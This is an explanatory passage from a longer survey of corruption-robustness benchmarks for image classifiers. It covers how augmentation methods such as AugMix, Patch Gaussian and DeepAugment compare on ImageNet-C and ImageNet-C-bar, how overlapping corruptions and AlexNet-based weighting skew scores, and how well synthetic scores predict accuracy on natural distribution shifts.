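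Distortions also stop being novel once models train on them. The LAION-C images are on a public website, where a later web crawl could collect them. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on the benchmark except for analysis, but a developer who gathers billions of images with little filtering may include it unknowingly. In their own experiment, training on the distortions raised accuracy on glitched images from 69.8% to 96.8%.

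## When training images resemble the test corruptions

Developers can prepare a model for a corruption test by choosing suitable augmentations, without using any of the test's images. How much this weakens the assumption that the corruptions are new to the model depends on how much training on one distortion helps with others. If it never helped, excluding ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions from training would be enough to keep the test new.

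*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* gave some early evidence of this. Its networks mastered the distortion they had trained on but failed on others. Training on one distortion sometimes helped a little with another and sometimes made performance on it worse.

The failures included two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than guessing on uniform noise. Two other networks were each trained on eight distortions that included one of these noises but not the other. Both did well on all eight but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out of their training. Guessing would score about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

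### Three ways to alter training images

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, took such failures as a sign that networks memorise fixed distortions, and designed an augmentation that varies much more. AugMix makes three copies of a photograph and puts each through a random chain of one to three simple operations, such as rotating it, shifting it or reducing the number of colour levels. It then overlays the results and blends them with the original:

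x′ = m·x + (1 − m)(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃).

Here x is the original, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the altered copies, w₁, w₂ and w₃ are random weights that add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. A long chain of operations can make an object unrecognisable. Overlaying several short chains adds variety while keeping the result close to the original.

AugMix also trains the network to give similar answers to different versions of a photograph. The network looks at the original and two mixtures, and produces three sets of probabilities for the categories: p₀, p₁ and p₂. If M is their average, the training penalty is proportional to

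JS = ⅓ [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)],

where KL(p‖M) measures how much p differs from M. The penalty is zero when all three sets agree. On CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of the benchmark, AugMix reduced one network's error from 27.5% to 10.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues had removed operations that overlap with the test corruptions, such as changes in brightness and contrast, and used no noise or blur.

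Patch Gaussian is a simpler method that adds Gaussian noise only inside a random square of each training image. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) developed it from two older methods with opposite weaknesses. Covering a random square with a plain colour improved clean accuracy but not robustness to noise. Adding Gaussian noise to the whole image improved robustness to noise but lowered one network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.2% to 94.1%. With Patch Gaussian, the same network's clean accuracy rose to 96.6%, and its mean corruption error fell by 20%.

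Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to training images, so the model trains on one of the 15 test corruptions. Lopes and colleagues therefore also calculated scores without the noise corruptions. On a version of ImageNet-C without the extra JPEG compression, Patch Gaussian reduced a ResNet-50's mean corruption error by 12.8%, but by only 3.1% when they left out the noise corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced Patch Gaussian's noise with uniform noise when they compared the method with AugMix.

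*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced the third method, DeepAugment. It passes a photograph through a neural network that turns one image into another, such as one built to compress or sharpen images. Along the way it disrupts the network, for instance by setting some of its internal values to zero or reversing their signs. The photograph comes out distorted but recognisable, and developers train on both the original and the distorted version. Using DeepAugment and AugMix together produced the mCE of 53.6 mentioned earlier.

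Hendrycks and colleagues describe the augmentations from both methods as disjoint from ImageNet-C's corruptions. The algorithms do differ, but different algorithms can produce similar images.

### Overlaid copies and motion blur

In a small experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with a single type of operation, and overlaid altered copies of each image as AugMix does. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which none had seen in training.

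Networks trained on shifted, sheared (slanted) or rotated copies made clearly fewer errors than a network trained on clean images. Training with three operations that change only colours and brightness did not reduce errors. Shifting, shearing and rotating probably help because several slightly shifted copies of a picture, laid over one another, look like a picture taken with a moving camera. AugMix overlays shifted copies in this way, although it contains no blur operation.

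### The minimal sample distance

To test this explanation more widely, Mintun and colleagues needed a measure of how similar two distortions are. They took a network trained with only standard augmentation and used the features from its last hidden layer. They described a distortion t by the average change it makes to these features:

f(t) = average over images x of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)],

where f̂(x) stands for the features of image x. Two distortions are close together if they change the features in similar ways.

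An augmentation scheme produces many different distortions, so the researchers also had to decide which of them to compare with the test corruption. They chose the nearest. Their *minimal sample distance* is

MSD = min ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖, over all a in A.

A is a large random sample of augmentations from the scheme, and f̄(c) is the average of f over random versions of the corruption.

A simplified example shows why Mintun and colleagues didn't use the average augmentation to measure distance. Suppose the features were a single number, with motion blur at 0 and impulse noise (random bright and dark pixels) at 10. A scheme that applies impulse noise to 10% of its images and motion blur to the rest has an average of 1, which is 9 away from impulse noise, even though its nearest sample is at distance 0. When they trained networks on mixtures like this, the error on impulse noise stayed low until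 almost none of the training images had impulse noise. They expected this, because networks can often memorise rare examples.

They then formed 512 (2⁹) schemes from every possible combination of nine basic operations, five geometric and four affecting colour. For each scheme, they trained a network, measured its error on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and calculated the scheme's distance from each corruption. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 (1 would mean that both put the schemes in the same order). It was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but only 0.35 for pixelation, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness. Distance therefore predicts error well for noise and blur, but poorly for a few other corruptions.

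The correlation could have another cause, because a scheme with more operations is more likely to include a close match to any given corruption and may also make a network more robust in general. To separate these effects, Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 augmentations from AugMix, sorted them by their distance from the test corruptions and trained networks on subsets of the same size. About 100 of the closest were enough to beat ordinary AugMix, which generates about five million different augmentations during training. The best result with close augmentations was only about one point better than ordinary AugMix, while choosing the most distant ones lowered accuracy by about five points.

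By distance, Patch Gaussian's images were close to the noise corruptions, as expected, but also to "glass blur", which shuffles neighbouring pixels and so leaves a grainy picture. The benchmark counts glass blur as a blur, so some of Patch Gaussian's gains outside the noise group may also come from training on noise.

### A second test with unfamiliar corruptions

If similarity explains much of the success of these methods, they should do worse on corruptions that don't resemble ImageNet-C. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar (written ImageNet-C̄). They started with 30 new distortions adapted from image filters and noise patterns available online, and kept them mild enough at every strength for people to recognise the picture.

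A heavily distorted image tends to be far from everything, so choosing the most distant distortions might have made the new test harder for all models. Mintun and colleagues therefore considered only sets of ten distortions on which a network with standard augmentation had an average error within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C. They sampled 100,000 such sets, measured how far each was from ImageNet-C, and kept the ten distortions that contributed most to the distance. These include a checkerboard that hides parts of the image, sparkles, wave patterns and ripples like those of light through water. The researchers fixed this procedure before they looked at how any of the special augmentations performed, so they did not pick corruptions that those methods handled badly.

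The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50 on both tests. AutoAugment is a set of augmentation recipes found by searching for high accuracy on clean images, and "repainted images" are training photographs redone in the style of artworks.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
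| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Repainted images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method gained less on the new corruptions. On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian and AugMix are practically tied, but on the new test AugMix kept more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian only an eighth. Anyone choosing between them by their ImageNet-C scores would have missed this difference. (The last two rows come from models that other researchers had trained with different settings, so their gains over the standard network are approximate.)

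Mintun and colleagues emphasise the increase in error from the old test to the new one, which was 7.3 points both for Patch Gaussian and for DeepAugment combined with AugMix. The equal increases don't show that the two methods relied equally on training images resembling the old test's corruptions, because the combination had gained far more on the old test. It also still had the lowest error in the table on the new test.

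Models that don't rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness showed no such pattern. Mintun and colleagues tested five. A vision transformer's error fell from 44.5% on the original corruptions to 41.1% on the new ones, while the error of a network pretrained on Instagram photographs rose from 38.1% to 39.2%. Error fell by more than two points for two of the other three and hardly changed for the third. The new corruptions are therefore not harder in general, which makes the lack of similar training images a more likely reason for the smaller gains.

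### How much robustness remains

Two of the ten corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar, the checkerboard and "blue noise" (a fine-grained noise pattern), account for nearly all of the average gain from AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian. When Mintun and colleagues excluded these two, the standard network's error was 57.4%, compared with 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian. AugMix's error was still about three points lower than the standard network's, at 54.3%.

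Both omitted corruptions may have been less new than the distances suggested. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that blue noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise, and suspect that their measure missed this. AutoAugment was the only method that did well on the checkerboard, perhaps because its shifts and rotations leave blank areas in the training images.

Most of the gain from the strongest combination, DeepAugment with AugMix, also comes from a few corruptions. Error fell by 34 points on blue noise, 31 on a pattern with a single spatial frequency and 15 on concentric waves. These three account for about 85% of the total improvement, and the average gain on the other seven was only two points. Leaving out a method's best results always makes it look worse, so two points is a pessimistic estimate of the general benefit. Still, the overall average of 9.4 points is a poor predictor of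 the gain a developer would see on the next unfamiliar corruption.

Mintun and colleagues are somewhat optimistic about the results of the broader schemes. AugMix and DeepAugment produce many kinds of distortion, and a network seems to need only a few examples similar to a corruption to benefit from them. Adding a new kind of augmentation therefore does little harm to performance on the corruptions a scheme already handles, and may help with one that nobody has tested. On this explanation, a broad scheme works because it is more likely to include something similar to a new corruption.

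More recent methods mostly show the same pattern. *Suppress and Diversify* describes a training method that favours the parts of a network whose responses change least when an image is corrupted. In eleven comparisons with different networks and training recipes, it lowered mCE on ImageNet-C every time, by 3.7 points on average. On ImageNet-C-bar the average reduction was 1.1 points, and mCE rose slightly in four of the eleven cases. For example, adding the method to AugMix reduced mCE from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but increased it from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C-bar.

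Some augmentations help more on the new corruptions. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on small images in 100 categories, using corruptions from both benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy on the original corruptions (%) | Accuracy on the newer corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic augmentation | 48.1 | 46.7 |
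| Random Erasing | 48.8 | 52.3 |
| Random Erasing, noise and TrivialAugment | 71.2 | 61.3 |

TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen operation to each image, and Random Erasing blanks out part of it. Together, they gained 23 points on the original corruptions and 15 on the newer ones, although Siedel and colleagues had excluded the noise types used in either test. Random Erasing alone gained less than one point on the original corruptions and nearly six on the newer ones. Similarity would explain this difference if the newer corruptions hide more of the picture, as the checkerboard does. ImageNet-C-bar is therefore not a neutral measure of general robustness. It tests augmentations designed with ImageNet-C in mind on unfamiliar corruptions, but it favours other augmentations.

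### Separate corruption types for tuning and testing

Mintun and colleagues suggest dividing augmentations and corruptions the way developers already divide images into training, validation and test sets. Developers would train with the augmentations, choose between methods using one group of corruptions, and run the final test on a different group.

The need for such a split is easy to overlook because ImageNet has more than a million photographs. But ImageNet-C has only 15 types of corruption, and many augmentation schemes use about ten basic operations. These are very small samples for learning to withstand new distortions, so a method can easily fit the test by accident.

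ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions are meant for tuning, but Mintun and colleagues warn that they are too similar to the main 15 to work well for this purpose. *BIRD* (2025), which transfers robustness from a teacher network to a student network, trains the teachers on the main 15 and tests the students on the extra four. The teachers' training therefore includes Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which resemble the speckle noise in the students' test. A good result would show that robustness carries over to similar corruptions, but it would be weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar ones.

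A better split would keep the groups far apart, as ImageNet-UA tries to do by reserving whole kinds of attack for its final test. That requires a reliable measure of similarity, but the minimal sample distance does poorly on brightness, pixelation and compression. The final test would also need enough types of corruption, since with only ten, removing two erased the apparent benefit of AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian. Publishing results for each corruption separately would at least let readers see whether a gain is broad or comes from a few familiar types.

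Even if a benchmark published separate training and test corruptions, training images would soon come to resemble the test corruptions. Banning the exact test algorithms from training wouldn't prevent this, as the motion-blur experiment shows. Mintun and colleagues want researchers to treat an augmentation similar to a test corruption as carefully as an identical one, which would mean reporting how closely the training images resemble the test images.

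### Two noises that look alike

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* seems to contradict these findings. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise failed on uniform noise, but it should have coped if robustness carries over between similar distortions.

One possible explanation is that the two noises look similar to people but a network processes them differently. Salt-and-pepper noise leaves some pixels unchanged, so a network might learn to ignore black and white pixels and use the rest. That strategy fails when uniform noise alters every pixel. Mintun and colleagues measure similarity by a network's features, which need not match human judgement. Neither study measured the distance between these two noises, so this explanation is a guess.

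The training also differed. In the 2018 experiments, a network was trained on one distortion at a time, at a few fixed strengths. AugMix combines operations at random strengths and blends the results. These blends cover much of the space between distortions, so they are more likely than a few fixed kinds of noise to resemble an unseen corruption.

The tests were also unusually severe. The images with uniform noise had no colour and only 30% of their normal contrast. A network could have gained some robustness to milder noise and still have done no better than guessing on these images.

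## Which corruptions are counted, and how much each weighs

A benchmark score is an average, so it depends on which corruptions the testers include and how much weight they give each one. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the world, but ImageNet-C gives all 15 of its types the same weight. The three types of noise therefore make up 20% of the score, the four types of blur 27%, and fog 7%. ImageNet-C doesn't include partly hidden objects, such as one half behind a post, so they don't affect the score.

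These weights matter because training that helps a model with one kind of corruption can make it worse at another.

### Coarse and fine patterns

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains many of these trade-offs by *spatial frequency*, which is how quickly brightness or colour changes across an image. A sky that darkens gradually towards the horizon has a low spatial frequency, and gravel or fur has a high one. Any digital image can be written as a sum of striped patterns, with wide stripes for low frequencies and narrow stripes for high ones. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each pattern. In ordinary photographs, the wide stripes are much stronger than the narrow ones.

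Yin and colleagues subtracted the clean image from the corrupted one and measured the frequencies in the difference. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it has far more fine detail than a photograph. Many blurs also act mostly on fine detail, removing or changing it. Fog and changes of contrast mainly alter the broad pattern of light and dark.

Classifiers can use both coarse and fine patterns. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on images reduced to their coarsest patterns, which look like blobs of colour, and accuracy was still above 30%. With only fine patterns that people can hardly see, it was above 50%. A corruption does the most damage when it disturbs the patterns a particular network relies on.

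### What training on noise costs

A network that trains on noisy images learns to rely less on fine detail. Yin and colleagues checked this by adding one striped pattern at a time to test images, always at the same strength. An ordinary network made many errors on all but the widest stripes, which have the lowest frequencies. A network trained with Gaussian noise did much better on narrow stripes but slightly worse on the widest ones. When they added strong noise at only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

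The same trade-off appears on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities for some of the 15 corruptions in the study.

| Corruption | Ordinary training (%) | Training with Gaussian noise (%) | AutoAugment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 78.3 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 85.6 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 84.9 |
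| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3 | 82.9 | 86.1 |

Noise training raised the average by nearly six points but lowered performance by 18 points in fog and 25 on contrast. A developer who looked only at the average might put the noise-trained network in a car and make the car worse in fog. Results on ImageNet were similar, with a gain of 25 points on Gaussian noise and a loss of 10 in fog.

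AutoAugment, which uses many kinds of operation, improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast operations. The trade-off therefore seems to come from training on one narrow kind of distortion, and a more varied scheme can largely avoid it.

Frequency doesn't explain everything. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same mix of frequencies as the fog corruption. The network became more robust to wide stripes but much worse in fog. At the highest severity, its accuracy was 46%, compared with 74% for an ordinary network. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but can't easily ignore coarse patterns, because those hold most of the information in a photograph. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo,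 2023) found that the frequencies a model is most sensitive to also depend on its training data, training method and design.

### Measuring overlap directly

Another way to find out whether two corruptions are related is to train on one and test on the other. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, turn this into a number. They train three copies of a network, one on clean images only, one partly on images with corruption 1 and one partly on images with corruption 2. For each copy they calculate the share of its clean accuracy that it keeps on each corruption. The *overlapping score* is

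O = max{0, ½ (G₁₂ / G₂₂ + G₂₁ / G₁₁)},

where Gᵢⱼ is how much training on corruption i raises the share kept on corruption j, compared with clean training. Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the corruption itself.

Suppose an ordinary network keeps 50% of its accuracy on either shot noise or impulse noise, and training on either noise raises the share for that noise to 90%. If training on shot noise also raises the share for impulse noise to 80%, and training on impulse noise raises the share for shot noise to 70%, the score is ½ (30/40 + 20/40), or about 0.63. The score is 1 for identical corruptions and 0 if training on neither corruption helps with the other.

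Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using 100 ImageNet categories and two network designs, which gave very similar results. The noises, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped significantly with one another. All of them damage fine texture, which fits the frequency-based account.

An experiment by Yin and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained networks on all the CIFAR-10-C corruptions they could generate except one, and tested on the one left out. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary training by 36 points on impulse noise, 28 on glass blur and 26 on shot noise, all of which closely resembled corruptions in the training set. The gain was 8 points on contrast and less than one on fog, although the ordinary network misclassified 10% of the foggy images and so had room to improve.

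### A score tilted towards noise and blur

If many corruptions in a benchmark overlap, a method that helps with one of them gets credit for the same improvement several times. To check ImageNet-C for this problem, Laugros and colleagues split its corruptions into two groups. One had the eight that contributed most to the overlap (the noises, the blurs and pixelation), and the other had the remaining seven. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four networks known to do well on the benchmark. One of the four was trained with ANT, which uses noise designed to fool the network.

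They also looked for distortions that didn't overlap with anything in ImageNet-C, and found two. "Border" paints over the edges of the image, and "obstruction" covers a randomly placed square with a plain colour. The table shows the change in corruption error from the ordinary network, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Training | Noises, blurs and pixelation | Other seven corruptions | Border | Obstruction |
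|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted and ordinary images | −10 | −5 | +3 | +6 |
| AugMix | −15 | −8 | −3 | 0 |
| ANT | −21 | −5 | +5 | +8 |
| DeepAugment | −22 | −10 | +7 | +9 |

All four methods gained about twice as much or more on the overlapping corruptions as on the rest. The ordinary network had somewhat more room to improve on the overlapping ones (81 against 73), but not enough to explain a fourfold difference like ANT's. Three of the four methods also made the network worse at recognising partly covered objects, which can't be detected from their ImageNet-C scores. AugMix was the exception, perhaps because its shifts and rotations leave blank edges in the training images.

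Laugros and colleagues call ImageNet-C unbalanced because they see no reason to value robustness to blur above robustness to changes in brightness. Whether some corruptions should count for more depends on the use. The maker of a night-time camera, for example, might want noise to count for more than a fifth of the score. But someone who wants evidence about unforeseen shifts has no reason to favor one corruption over another, and a benchmark that measures nearly the same ability seven or eight times gives less evidence than its 15 types suggest.

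### Counting three noises as one

The CIFAR-10-C results from Yin and colleagues show that overlap can determine which model ranks first. An example would be a benchmark of five corruptions (speckle noise, shot noise, impulse noise, fog and contrast).

| Corruption | Ordinary network (%) | Noise-trained network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 91.7 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 |
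| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 |
| Average, each corruption counted separately | 72.9 | 79.2 |
| Average, the three noises counted as one | 78.8 | 72.7 |

The noise-trained network beats the ordinary network by six points if each noise counts separately, but loses by six points if the noises are first averaged into one result.

The reversal depends on this benchmark having so few corruptions. With all 15 corruptions in the study, merging the noises only reduces the noise-trained network's lead from 5.6 points to 2.7. A few duplicates affect a larger benchmark less, but they could still change the order of models with similar scores.

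### Designing a more balanced set

*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* uses overlap to sort synthetic corruptions into categories. It then identifies three factors to consider when choosing a benchmark's set of corruptions: how many categories the set represents, how evenly it represents them, and how many corruptions it contains.

The method is meant to produce a score that agrees more closely with robustness to natural shifts, and the paper uses it to build a new benchmark, ImageNet-Syn2Nat.

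If designers choose corruptions because scores on them agree with scores on particular natural test sets, some of that agreement may come from the selection. Such a benchmark needs checking against natural shifts that the designers didn't use to choose the corruptions.

### Overlap between unlikely pairs

Testers usually group corruptions by their cause, as ImageNet-C does with noise, blur, weather and digital effects. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) suggests that this grouping can miss the closest links between corruptions. Hasan and Peng tested 26 models that count people in photographs of crowds, using four image collections and 23 corruptions in six families, including weather, optics and transmission faults.

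The rank correlation between two corruptions compares how much each increased the counting error of every model on every collection. Of the 253 pairs of corruptions, only one had a correlation above 0.90, and seven more were between 0.80 and 0.90. The median correlation was 0.66 within families and 0.51 between them. But the strongest correlations were between corruptions from different families. Lens flare, an optical fault, and haze, a weather effect, had a correlation of 0.94, and vignetting (dark corners caused by the lens) and cast shadows had one of 0.89.

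The lists mix differences between models with differences between image collections. Relative errors were especially large on one collection, whose clean errors were small, and this may have raised many of the correlations. Even so, the results suggest that few of the 23 corruptions are near-duplicates.

Hasan and Peng kept all the correlated pairs because the remedies differ. A lens hood might reduce flare but would do nothing about haze. Laugros and colleagues instead suggest adding a corruption only if it overlaps with none already in the set. The two approaches suit different purposes. An engineer diagnosing a camera needs separate results for flare and haze, while someone estimating general robustness shouldn't count them as two independent pieces of evidence. A benchmark can serve both purposes by publishing every result and combining closely related corruptions only in the average.

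### How strong is severity 3?

Severity settings also affect how much each corruption weighs, because a corruption that barely changes an image can hardly separate good models from bad ones. ImageNet-C's five severity levels are algorithm settings, and they don't correspond to equal steps in what people see.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measures the visual effect of a corruption with an existing formula that estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives. The scale runs from 0 for an unchanged image to 1 when none of that information is left. The paper divides the scale into 40 bands and counts a band as covered if a test has at least 20 images in it. Across nine ImageNet-C corruptions, coverage ranged from 33% of the scale for motion blur and glass blur to 59%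 for brightness.

Gaps in a benchmark's coverage of the scale can change the results. ImageNet-C has almost no images with Gaussian noise in the milder half of the scale. On its noisy images, a network trained only on repainted pictures was more accurate than a related network trained on both repainted pictures and ordinary photographs. When Shen and colleagues tested both networks over the whole scale, the second was more accurate.

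Shen and colleagues' measure gives equal weight to every level of visual damage, so nearly destroyed images count as much as nearly perfect ones. Few cameras produce images in those proportions. The researchers accept that other weights may suit other uses, such as giving heavy snow more weight for a system in the Arctic. The measure also works only for changes to pixels, not for rotations or changes of viewpoint.

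They also measured human accuracy with 7,718 online participants, who saw each image for a fifth of a second. Human accuracy fell in much the same way for four kinds of noise, and in much the same way for five kinds of blur. Networks were less consistent, and under very strong noise the best ones did better on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise. Merging corruptions because they look alike might therefore combine some that networks handle differently.

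*SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C to study ways of steering a model's internal representations, leaves out severity 5, the strongest setting, because the object is often no longer visible. An error on such an image reveals little about the model. *SwordBench* also found that Gaussian noise visibly reduced CLIP's accuracy from severity 3, while the similar shot noise did so only from severity 4.

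Hasan and Peng based some of their settings on measurements. They set the length of motion blur as a fraction of the distance between neighbouring heads, because a blur of five pixels matters more in a dense crowd than in a sparse one. They also chose rain and snow settings whose contrast, brightness or colour fell within the range of real bad-weather photographs. The corruptions still differ greatly in difficulty. Averaged over levels, blurring the far part of a scene increased counting error by 99%, while adding a cast shadow increased it by 12%.

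### The effect of saving the images as JPEG files

ImageNet-C's published files are slightly compressed JPEGs. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) shows that this compression can greatly lower a network's accuracy, even though people can hardly see the difference. It tested networks on the published files and on images that were distorted and passed to the network without being saved. On the strongest Gaussian noise, a network trained with such noise correctly classified 57% of the unsaved images but only 10% of the published ones.

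The table compares this kind of network with an ordinary one. The noise figures are averages over five severities, and the fog figures are for the highest severity.

| Test images | Ordinary network (%) | Noise-trained network (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, unsaved | 40.3 | 67.5 | +27.2 |
| Gaussian noise, JPEG files | 36.6 | 40.3 | +3.7 |
| Fog, unsaved | 51.0 | 39.6 | −11.4 |
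| Fog, JPEG files | 42.9 | 40.3 | −2.5 |

Compression hid most of the benefit and most of the harm of noise training. A researcher with only the published files would have concluded that noise training makes little difference.

CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem, because its files store the pixel values without compression. Taori and colleagues tested most corruptions with both the published files and freshly distorted images, and treated the two as separate conditions. Fixed files keep the test the same for everyone, and many real images are JPEGs. But results from the two forms are not comparable, even when the corruption and severity have the same names.

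### What dividing by AlexNet does

The mean corruption error divides a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's, so that hard corruptions don't dominate the average. This also gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet made fewer errors. AlexNet was wrong on 56.5% of the images with changed brightness and 88.6% of those with Gaussian noise, so one percentage point of error on brightness counts about 1.6 times as much as one point on noise.

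Hendrycks and Dietterich say that "any baseline will do", including one that is always wrong, which would give a plain average. The choice may seldom matter with AlexNet, which does badly on nearly every corruption. It matters more when the baseline network does well on some corruptions. For CIFAR-10-C, Yin and colleagues divided the error on each corruption by that of their own ordinary network, which was wrong on 5% of the images with changed brightness and 46% of those with impulse noise. A percentage point of error on brightness therefore counted about nine times as much as one on impulse noise.

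Noise training looks much less effective with these weights. It reduced the plain average error by a quarter, from 22.7% to 17.1%, but the mean corruption error only from 100 to 98, because its higher error on fog and contrast counted heavily. Training against deliberate attacks raised average accuracy from 77% to 81%, but it also raised the mean corruption error from 100 to 108, which indicates a less robust network. Both summaries are correct, but a plain average counts every extra mistake equally, while the mean corruption error uses ratios, so a doubling of errors is equally bad whether they rise from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%.

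### Changes that move or hide objects

Weighting can't make up for a corruption that isn't in the set. None of ImageNet-C's 15 types rotates the picture, changes the viewpoint or blocks out part of the object. Snow and frost cover some of the image, and the elastic distortion stretches small regions, but the object stays where it was. ImageNet-P includes slight rotations, tilts and sideways shifts, but it measures only how stable a model's predictions are.

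One reason to leave such changes out is that they can alter the correct answer. If a crop removes the dog from a photograph, "dog" is no longer the right label. Hasan and Peng faced this problem in crowd counting because seven of their 23 corruptions, including crops and foreground obstacles, can remove people from view. They subtract the hidden heads from the correct count and adjust the error for the share of people still visible. Narrowing the field of view removed between 12% and 80% of the heads, depending on the setting and the image collection. This takes more work than adding noise, but it lets a benchmark include changes that ImageNet-C leaves out.

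## Do synthetic scores predict accuracy on natural shifts in image recognition?

Even a well-balanced set of corruptions is a poor test of robustness to unforeseen shifts unless models that do well on it also do well on shifts that nobody simulated. To check this, researchers run many classifiers on both corrupted images and unmodified photographs that show natural shifts, and see whether the same ones do well on both. In 2020, one large comparison found almost no relationship between the two results, and another study found a close one.

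### 204 classifiers on both kinds of test

Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2020 under 213 test conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. Of the classifiers, 78 were ordinary ones that defined the line for effective robustness, 86 had a robustness treatment such as augmentation or training against attacks, and others were trained on far more data. The natural test sets were ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and the two collections of video frames.

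The researchers calculated each model's effective robustness (its accuracy beyond what its clean accuracy predicts) on every test. They then correlated the results across tests, leaving out the ordinary models. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 none. The correlation between corruptions and ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so effective robustness to corruptions accounted for only about 6% (0.24²) of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation between deliberate attacks and ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

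Results for single corruptions and other natural sets varied widely. The table comes from a separate calculation in the same study, which gives 0.25 instead of 0.24 for the first figure. The last two columns use video frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust. The first of these columns uses one frame from each clip, and the second uses the worst of the frames around it.

| Synthetic test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single video frames | Worst nearby frame |
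|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Average of attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Brightness, published files | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Brightness, unsaved images | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Gaussian blur, published files | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian noise, published files | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Contrast, published files | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.61 |

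Brightness was the best single predictor for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but much of its advantage disappeared when the images had not been saved as JPEG files. The higher correlations may therefore reflect robustness to compression as much as to brightness. The study also compared dozens of synthetic tests, so some of the best correlations will be partly due to luck. No test predicted every natural shift well. Attacks and Gaussian noise had the highest correlations in the table for the worst nearby frame, but they were nearly useless for predicting accuracy on ImageNetV2.

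A high correlation also doesn't mean that training on a corruption will help with the natural shift. One model trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point of accuracy when the saturation changed, compared with 12 for an ordinary model. On the natural shift between video frames, it lost 18 points, almost as many as the ordinary model's 19.

### Gains from more varied training data

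Most of the robustness treatments gave no consistent benefit on natural shifts, with the main exception of training on larger and more varied datasets. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 categories had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images reached 1.5 points. These gains were small. A very large network that also learned from 300 million Google images still lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 points predicted from its clean accuracy.

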